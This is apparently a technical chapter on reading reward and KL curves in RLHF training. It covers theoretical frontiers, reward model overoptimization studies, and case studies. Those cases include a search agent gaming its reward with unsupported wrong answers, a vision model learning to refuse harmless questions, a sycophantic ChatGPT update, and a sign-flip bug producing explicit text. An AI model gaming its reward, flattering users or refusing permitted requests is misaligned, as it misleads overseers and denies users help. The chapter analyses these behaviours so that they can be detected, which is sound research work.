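Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting multiplies the density, which is proportional to e^{−r²/2}, by e^{r/β}. Completing the square turns the product into a constant times e^{−(r − 1/β)²/2}. The optimal policy's scores are therefore normal with the same spread and a mean of 1/β. The KL, half the squared distance between the two means, is 1/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

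reward = √(2 · KL)

| β (slope of the frontier) | KL in nats | Mean reward | Reward ÷ KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The ratio falls by a factor of four from the top row to the bottom, even though each row describes the best policy possible at its KL, so a falling ratio is not by itself a sign of trouble. The ratio also starts very high (10 at 0.02 nats), and it is unreliable in the first steps of a run because the KL estimate is mostly noise. The numerator has to be the gain over the reference policy's average score. If the reference policy's scores averaged 5 instead of 0, dividing the raw score by the KL would give 3.5 in the middle row.

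If the scores for responses to the same prompt have standard deviation σ, the frontier becomes σ√(2 · KL). Differences between prompts are excluded because the policy affects only the responses. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their scores to a variance of 1 across prompts and responses together. If half of that variance came from differences between prompts, the largest possible reward gain at a KL of 2 nats would be 1.41 instead of 2.

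Real scores aren't exactly normal, and the shape of their upper tail determines how fast the frontier flattens. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that no algorithm can achieve a gain above √(2σ² · KL) when the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². With somewhat heavier tails, the limit includes an extra term proportional to the KL, so the ratio of gain to KL need not fall towards zero.

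A pass/fail reward stops rising once every answer passes. If 30% of the reference policy's answers to a problem pass, the lowest-KL policy that always passes keeps those answers in their original proportions, at a KL of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. Moving further from the reference can't raise the reward. With the KL coefficient β at zero, the objective doesn't favour this policy over others that always pass. *DAPO* (2025), which trains long-reasoning models on pass/fail rewards, dropped the KL penalty on the grounds that these models can move far from the starting model anyway. In such a run, any rise in KL after the reward levels off is wasted, but the objective doesn't discourage it.

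### What do measured curves look like?

Ziegler and colleagues computed the frontier for a case in which they knew the reward exactly. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write positive text, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's log odds that a review is positive. To estimate the optimum for each β, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by e^{r/β}. PPO policies trained on the usual two million continuations fell well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

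The computed curve doesn't extend to high KL, where the PPO policies kept earning more reward, because the computation this method needs grows exponentially with KL. At 8 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 3,000 times less likely under the reference, and at 20 nats it is nearly 500 million times less likely, so a set of samples from the reference will almost never include one.

The derivation also helps explain why their runs with the same β could end at quite different KLs. For a fixed reward and reference, each β has one optimal policy and therefore one KL, so those runs can't all have reached the optimum. In many runs, β is so small that the policy can't practically reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If the reference policy's scores were normally distributed with unit variance, the optimum would lie at 556 nats, with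 a mean reward 33 standard deviations above the reference. Engineers stop such a run before it gets there, at a point where the curve's slope may be much greater than β.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) plots reward against the square root of the KL for policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The curves were roughly straight, and roughly parallel when all the policies trained against the same reward model, though some of the smaller policies were unstable. The KL penalty had little effect on the curves' shape because it rarely exceeded 0.1. Its coefficient, β, was 0.001, and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats. On the paper's reward scale, a difference of 0.1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time.

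Their explanation for the straight line between reward and the square root of KL is that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to its square. They inferred that most of training stays within the range of small changes, but the inference is weak because the normal distribution gives exactly the same line for changes of any size. Their guess that the line might be an upper bound on reward has better support, since Mroueh proved a bound of this form. For monitoring, the plot is more useful than the ratio. In a sound run the plot should look roughly straight, and a bend to the right means that KL is growing faster than the reward justifies.

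### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training, and its KL has a simple formula. Rank the reference's responses by score and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such draws has density n u^{n−1}, so the KL is the average of log(n u^{n−1}) over that density:

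KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With normal scores, best-of-n stays close to the frontier:

| n | KL in nats | Mean score, best-of-n | Frontier at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, the reference produces two outputs equally often, one of them better. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the better output, so its KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long free text but a poor one for one-word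 answers. Where the formula overstates the KL, best-of-n looks less efficient than it is, and a reinforcement learning run plotted next to it looks better than it should.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted all of this together for two tasks. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, though they found about 1,000 were usually enough. They then tuned PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model). The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the KL range of the estimated frontier, across all the settings they tried.

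| | Safety, 7-billion-parameter model, up to 9.14 nats | Summaries, 1-billion-parameter model, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

At high KL, best-of-n nearly matches the frontier partly because of how the frontier was estimated. Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce a KL above log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and at that limit the method picks the best sample, as best-of-10,000 does. The true frontier may be higher there. The trained policies earned 23% to 45% less than even this estimate, and the gap persisted after extensive tuning, so a run a quarter below the frontier is ordinary. Ziegler and colleagues largely closed their gap with longer training, but on a simpler task.

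A point clearly above the frontier is more suspicious, because no policy can reach it. Either the frontier estimate is too low, the logged KL is too small, or the reward has changed since the engineer scored the reference responses.

### KL spent without reward

The horizontal distance from a policy to the frontier has an exact meaning. Choose the β at which the optimal policy π* has the same mean reward as the policy π. The earlier formulas then give

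KL(π‖ρ) = KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the minimum KL needed to reach this reward. The second is the excess KL, which equals the policy's divergence from the lowest-KL policy with the same reward.

Suppose responses vary in two independent features, each normal with unit variance, and the reward depends only on the first. A policy that shifts the mean of the first feature by a and the second by b gets a reward of a and has a KL of (a² + b²)/2 nats. If a is 2 and b is 0, the KL is 2 nats. If the policy also shifts the second feature by 3.5, say by changing its tone in a way that doesn't affect the reward model's score, the reward is still 2 but the KL is 8.1 nats. The shift in the second feature accounts for about three quarters of that KL and adds no reward.

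Training produces such side effects because each response gets only one score, so the update can raise the probability of every token in a high-scoring response, including tokens that had nothing to do with the score. Averaging over more samples cancels some of these accidental changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that too few samples per prompt may explain part of the gap they found, but they leave the question open. Training settings also matter a great deal. On the safety task, the best gain in a PPO run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the learning rate, β and similar settings.

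Excess KL can also shrink later in a run. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against KL during training. The curve for ordinary RLHF was hook-shaped because KL overshot and then fell as the algorithm converged. Their method, ABC, divides the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Its curve rose more smoothly and showed a higher reward at almost every KL.

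A penalty can produce this hook even when nothing is wrong with the reward. Early updates are noisy and change the policy in many ways that don't raise the reward. Once the reward stops rising quickly, the penalty gradually undoes those changes, so the KL falls while the reward holds. Chan and colleagues gave all their runs the same KL target, so a controller that raised β during the overshoot may have contributed. They warn that stopping training when the KL passes a limit may end such a run too early. A run without a penalty has no comparable force to bring the KL back down.

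### What can the ratio compare?

The ratio of gain to KL is most useful for comparing two runs that share a reward function, a reference policy and a set of prompts. If both have the same KL, the one with the higher reward has changed less in ways that don't raise reward. Comparing ratios at the same training step can mislead because the runs may have different KLs, and a run at 8 nats will usually have a lower ratio than a run at 2 nats even if each has the highest reward possible at its KL. Dividing the gain by √KL instead removes most of this effect.

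Small differences in the ratio may be noise. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and another method and plotted each run's final reward against its final KL. The points didn't follow a steady trend, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated PPO on the summarisation task with five random seeds, the area under the reward–KL curve ranged from 1.7 to 2.4.

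Ratios from different reward functions aren't comparable, because the units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying every score and β by 10 makes the ratio ten times as large but doesn't change the optimal policy or its KL. At the right-hand ends of the two estimated frontiers in the table above, the ratios differ sixfold, at 0.30 for safety and 0.05 for summaries, and neither figure reflects poor optimisation.

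Rescaling the scores while keeping β fixed changes the policy. With normal scores of unit variance and a β of 0.5, doubling the scores raises the KL at the optimum from 2 nats to 8 and the mean reward from 2 to 8 in the new units. The ratio of reward to KL is 1.0 in both cases because, with normal scores, it always equals 2β at the optimum. In a fully converged run, the ratio therefore mostly reflects the engineer's choice of β.

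Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores on each prompt corrects for a change in the scores' units but not for a nonlinear transformation of them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passed the scores through a function that levels off for responses that are already good. Its runs then needed a smaller β to reach the same KL as runs with the raw scores, because improving good responses further added less reward to offset the KL penalty.

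No correction of this kind can show whether the reward is the right one. The derivation holds for any function r, including one that counts exclamation marks. If those counts were roughly normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, a policy trained to maximise them would follow the same straight line against √KL as one trained on careful human judgments. The derivation also holds for −r, so a run can lie exactly on the frontier of its proxy reward while its gold reward falls.

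## Why can reward rise while the outputs get worse?

Training maximises the logged reward, so a rising curve shows that the optimiser is working, even if the reward is a poor measure of output quality.

The formula for the optimal policy shows when true quality rises along with the logged reward. Write t for 1/β again, so that a larger t means a weaker KL penalty, and let π_t be the policy that reweights the reference policy's responses by e^{tr}. Take any other score g, such as human judgment of quality. Its average under π_t changes at the rate

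dE[g]/dt = Cov(g, r)

The covariance is over responses sampled from π_t. (The derivative of log π_t with respect to t is r minus its average, and multiplying by g and averaging gives the covariance.) If g is the proxy reward r, the covariance is the variance of r, which can't be negative, so the proxy reward never falls as the penalty weakens. The gold reward rises only while it correlates positively with the proxy among the responses the policy currently produces, so overoptimization starts where that correlation reaches zero.

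A reward model's validation accuracy usually describes different responses, those of the reference policy or something close to it. Suppose responses differ only in length, and let x be the length in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, normally distributed. Readers like longer answers up to a point, so true quality is x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 5. The reference policy almost never writes anything that long. The shorter of two of its responses would be the better one in fewer than one comparison in a trillion, so a reward model that had learned "longer is better" would look perfect on validation data. Policies that maximise x then do as follows:

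| KL in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 72 | 12 | −2.4 |

All five policies lie exactly on the proxy's reward–KL frontier. The values in the third column start to fall at 12.5 nats, but the first two columns show no change there.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Finding such a peak in a real system requires measuring the gold reward at many points, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used this gold model to score pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. From 100,000 such comparisons, with 10% set aside for validation, they trained proxy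 reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With d for √KL, and the gold reward measured from the initial policy's average, these formulas fitted the curves:

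best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the measured gold scores. They depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The length example above follows the first formula exactly, with α = √2 and β = 0.2.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds for very small changes in the policy.

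Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined later and less. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. According to the paper, single prompts are noisy, and the gold score's rise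 and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The pothole answer's score also shows that the gold reward is itself an imperfect model.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
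| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

An engineer can't get α or β from the dashboard, because both come from gold scores. Borrowing them from another project is risky, since the location of the peak in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on their ratio. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.35, the gold reward peaks at 41 nats, but lowering β to 0.30 moves the peak to 106 nats. A somewhat better reward model can therefore more than double the KL at which training should stop, and a somewhat worse one can halve it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, notes a related gap in earlier work, most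 of which takes the proxy as given and doesn't examine how much divergence the preference data can support.

Neither the KL curve nor the proxy reward curve changes visibly when the gold reward peaks. Without a penalty, the KL in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, both before and after the peak. The proxy reward curved slightly at low KL, then rose roughly linearly with √KL, as it also does in a sound run, and kept rising long after the gold reward had started to fall.

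KL thresholds don't carry over between algorithms. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and it also overoptimized at a much higher KL. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, though PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Noise alone can't produce the decline

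Every reward model is noisy, and the noise wastes some of the optimisation. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward. Among responses whose proxy score is 2 above average, the expected gold score is only 1 above average, because half of the excess is noise. The expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues proved this and concluded that something else must cause the fall in gold reward.

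"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the main cause is the one in the length example: as training moves the policy away from the text on which the reward model learned, a feature that used to go with quality stops doing so. The paper calls this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It interprets noise as lowering α and extremal errors as producing β. It also warns that the models it tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

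Human labelers sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. The synthetic design leaves out this source of error, which no model of their labels can correct. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so their scores may have matched each other more closely than a reward model's scores match human judgments. Both limitations suggest that overoptimization could be worse in practice than in the experiment.

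Other studies support the basic finding. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

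### Does a KL penalty change the gold curve?

A KL penalty could help by stopping the policy before the gold reward peaks, or by producing more gold reward at the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the KL coefficient with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, not on the coefficient. The penalty made the runs level off sooner, so it worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

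Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of his RLHF textbook, that a higher penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though training may take more steps. The chapter cites no experiment for this claim, which contradicts the measurement by Gao and colleagues, though they say their result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a large enough coefficient, 0.2, eliminated overoptimization with a single reward model but considerably reduced final performance. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a large coefficient also keeps the KL low. On the published evidence, a penalty affects where a run ends up on the gold curve but doesn't change the curve itself.

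Reward can rise while outputs get worse even under a KL penalty, plausibly because the penalty discourages all movement away from the reference model. It removes changes that earn no proxy reward, but it treats changes that do earn it the same way whether the reward comes from better answers or from the reward model's mistakes. A penalised run can also settle at a stable KL beyond the point where output quality peaks, and the logged KL and reward curves are then flat and show no sign of trouble.

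### Large errors at a tiny KL

In those experiments, quality fell only after the policy had moved a long way. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a small KL does not protect against this if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above T shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of T as T grows.

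The construction starts from the reference policy, whose average reward we can set to zero. Let P(T) be the probability that a response from this policy scores above T.

1. Choose a target gain c and a much larger threshold T.
2. Raise the total probability of the responses that score above T to c/T, multiplying each one's probability by the same factor.
3. Scale down all the other responses to compensate.

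A fraction c/T of the responses now scores more than T, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/T) log(1/P(T)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(T)) grows more slowly than T, so as T increases, the KL shrinks towards zero while the average reward still rises by at least about c. The table gives the KL for c = 10.

| Tail of the reward distribution | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
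|---|---|---|
| Heavy: P(T) = T⁻³ | 0.15 nats | 0.0024 nats |
| Light: P(T) = e⁻ᵀ | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

Suppose that the reward is true quality plus an error, and that the error is heavy-tailed but quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that average quality then can't change much at a tiny KL, while the proxy reward can grow without limit. The policy in the top left cell would look excellent on a dashboard, with a reward gain of at least 10 at a KL of 0.15 nats, but 99% of its responses would be ordinary and 1% would have extremely high scores. Plotting the median reward beside the mean would expose this case, because the median would hardly move.

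The proof needs few assumptions. The reward must depend only on the finished text, as it does in most language-model training, and its average under the reference policy must be finite. The proof does not require quality and error to be independent. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have an upper limit, but a wide enough range of rewards has the same practical effect.

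The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the top left cell, the reference policy gives the responses above the threshold a combined probability of one in a billion. Two million samples from it would almost certainly contain none, so an optimiser would have to approach them through intermediate responses. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary penalised training to more often increase both reward and KL. They think the danger is greater when a controller holds the KL at a target, because the policy can then gain reward by making its rare errors more extreme.

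They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in reward. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore doesn't look like a present danger for these reward models. It is easier to imagine with rewards such as trading profit, which is known to be heavy-tailed. It can't happen with bounded rewards, including pass/fail checks.

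The light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, because the paper also proves that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of quality. In that case, quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

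A small example shows how much it matters whether the size of a reward model's errors depends on response quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses exactly right when their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the model is unbiased. But the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the average quality of the selected responses back to zero, the average for all responses.

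### A search agent that stopped finding answers

Verma describes a recent case from a small project that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions using a search tool. The reward was the sum of five terms: the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, a bonus if the retrieved passages supported the answer, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. A response with a wrong answer could still get the bonus and avoid the penalties.

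At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right on average. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%. The training score, which had risen earlier in the run, stood at about 0.50, and the measure of support from retrieved passages had reached about 88%. Around step 1,302, the run broke down visibly, with outputs hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the breakdown returned at step 1,416.

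The fall in accuracy may be less certain than it looks. Verma says the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If both averages came from evaluations of that size over six datasets, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 8 points, which is larger than the fall. But the breakdown that followed makes a real decline more likely.

Verma's remedy was to scale the other four terms by how correct the answer was. The new reward multiplied their sum by F/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the overlap score, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. The method works only if the agent is right reasonably often, because otherwise the other terms have almost no effect.

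### A vision model that learned to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the problem in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family judged the results but took no part in this training. For the smallest model, the reward rose steadily while the judge's ratings fell to almost one point below those of the supervised starting model, on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6% of that model's responses as reward hacking, which included needless refusals. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 was in place throughout.

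The scoring rule explains much of this. Refusing a risky request scored +3 and answering it scored −3. Answering a harmless request scored +1.5 and refusing it scored −1.5. The training set had 415 harmless prompts and 234 risky ones, so from these scores a policy that refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. A penalty of 0.01 points per word also took a full point off a 100-word answer. A policy could therefore easily earn more reward by refusing everything, although most of the prompts deserved an answer.

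Larger models exploited the rule less, but even at 32 billion parameters the judge rated 54.9% of responses below the starting model's. When Yao and colleagues added credit for overlap with a reference answer, the average rating rose above the starting model's at every size, but 26.4% of responses at 32 billion parameters were still worse. The average gold reward can therefore be positive even when many responses have become worse.

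One proposed statistic that engineers could add to a dashboard covers only the prompts on which the proxy scores the trained model's response above the starting model's. It is the share of the trained model's responses to those prompts that a judge labels as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share over all prompts, the apparent gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses. It was higher in several of the settings tested. The judge was an AI, and its labels were not checked against human ratings on a large scale.

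### ChatGPT's agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

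The account includes no reward or KL curves, so we can't tell what a training dashboard would have displayed, but it does describe the later checks. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results.

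The user trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. A model that had learned to please raters would likely do well in the trial.

### A second score beside the first

The main remedy is to plot the proxy reward beside a second score that training doesn't use. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant did this. As Lambert describes it, the researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

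Both models should score the same responses. Normalising each model's scores on the reference policy's responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did, puts the two curves on a common scale. Some gap between the curves is normal because training partly selects for the first model's noise. If the second model's score levels off or falls while the first model's score keeps rising, that is a sign of overoptimization.

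An evaluation needs enough prompts to detect when outputs start to get worse. Verma gives the 95% margin of error for a pass rate near 50% as ±16 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000, so a decline of two or three points between checkpoints can easily go unnoticed.

The second score also has to be wrong in different places from the first. Two models trained on separate halves of one dataset have different random errors, but they share any error that comes from the data. In the length example, almost every comparison between the reference policy's responses is consistent with "longer is better". A second reward model fitted to more of those comparisons would learn the same rule, and its score would keep rising past 12.5 nats along with the first. Labels on the policy's current output would reveal the mistake, because readers in that example prefer a response 6 standard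 deviations longer than average to one 7 standard deviations longer.

Fresh labels can also repair the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new data and retraining the reward model k times over a run would add βd log k to the final gold reward, where β is their fitted constant. With the invented values used earlier, four rounds would add 3.1 to a peak of 2.2. This extrapolates from their formula by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the values of d add up. They expect the estimate to fail for large k.

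### Ensembles and the errors they share

The training reward can also combine scores from several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Under the last two, a response scores well only if the models agree that it is good.

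Some experiments reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the cautious methods showed no overoptimization, while simply averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large to eliminate it.

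This works if at least one model avoids the mistake. Suppose a bad response gets scores of 4.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.84, but the lowest score is −0.1, so the policy gains nothing from exploiting the first model. If the scores are 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.0, the lowest is still 1.9 and the variance is tiny, so the response gets a high reward under both cautious methods. Models with the same pretraining and the same comparisons are likely to make many such mistakes together. The synthetic experiments probably understate this problem because their labels were reversed at random, which affects each model somewhat differently. A consistent human preference for flattery would bias all five models in the same direction. Earlier work that Yao and colleagues cite found that ensembles only partly solved the problem in image generation.

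An ensemble's disagreement is useful for monitoring even if only one member supplies the reward. If the spread of scores widens as the KL grows, the policy is probably writing text that the reward models can't score reliably. But once the spread is part of the reward, training optimizes it too, and the policy can learn to produce errors on which the models agree. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score has a milder version of the same effect. Part of that score is luck, so the final evaluation needs data that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

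## Would a reward with its sign flipped show up?

With an inverted reward, the optimiser works normally but makes the worst responses more probable from the first update. Overoptimization, by contrast, usually sets in only after training has moved the policy some distance. Whether the reward and KL curves reveal the inversion depends mostly on where in the code the sign changed.

### The GPT-2 run of 2019

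The best-known case comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who were training GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. A code refactor introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

Labelers were told to choose the most positive and happy continuation, but to treat sexually explicit or other offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A reward model fitted to such choices gives explicit text very low scores, and the flipped sign turned these into very high ones. The policy quickly learned to produce what Ziegler and colleagues call "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The text stayed fluent, but it was always explicit, even when the opening was innocent.

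The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a bad run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the assembly line. The suggestion only makes sense if labelers were reading the policy's output during training, so some of them probably saw the explicit text before the researchers did. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving its label as about 30 minutes.

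Fresh labels would have made this run worse, although they can repair an overoptimized reward model. Each new label made the reward model better at identifying what people disliked, and because the sign was flipped, training steered the language model towards it more accurately. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, describes this feedback loop.

### Which signs changed?

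OpenAI didn't publish the faulty code or any curves from the run, and its description of the bug is ambiguous. The correct objective is r − β·KL. If "the reward" means the score r, flipping both signs gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

Maximizing −r plus β times the KL should produce gibberish. Because the KL is a convex function of the policy, this objective is highest when the policy always gives the single response with the largest value of −r(y) + β log(1/ρ(y)), where ρ is the reference policy. If a continuation has 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference, its log(1/ρ) is 332 nats. With β at 0.15, that adds 50 to the objective, which is far larger than the typical differences in reward between ordinary continuations, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.

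OpenAI's description of the bug makes more sense if "the reward" means the whole penalised reward, r − β·KL. Flipping that gives −r + β·KL, which fits OpenAI's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. Flipping the KL penalty as well gives −r − β·KL, where the score is inverted but the penalty still works, and this fits the fluent but terrible text. This interpretation is inferred from the output, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The video script gives the same interpretation, with the KL term flipped twice and the score once. Its suggestion that someone deleted a single minus sign is a guess.

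Another experiment by Ziegler and colleagues supports the inference. When they trained a policy on the sentiment classifier without a KL penalty, it wrote gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. Adding an entropy bonus didn't help. Since removing the penalty was enough to ruin the text, reversing it probably wouldn't have kept the text fluent.

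The KL curve of the faulty run could have looked ordinary if the penalty had been working. For the sentiment task with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the KL at 10 nats. Restricting a policy to a set of responses that the reference produces with probability p gives a KL of log(1/p) nats, so 10 nats is enough to restrict it to responses that the reference produces about once in 22,000 samples. If the reference continued a passage with explicit text even that rarely, a policy could write only explicit text and still meet the target.

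### Four sign bugs and their curves

The table gives predictions for four bugs in a PPO run. "Logged reward" means the raw score.

| Bug | What training maximises | Logged reward | KL from the reference | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score flipped before logging | −r − β·KL | Rises | Looks normal | Fluent and bad |
| Score flipped after logging | −r − β·KL | Falls steadily | Looks normal | Fluent and bad |
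| Whole penalised reward flipped after logging | −r + β·KL | Falls | Runs away | Gibberish |
| Only the KL penalty flipped | r + β·KL | Rises at first, then unpredictable | Runs away | Gibberish |

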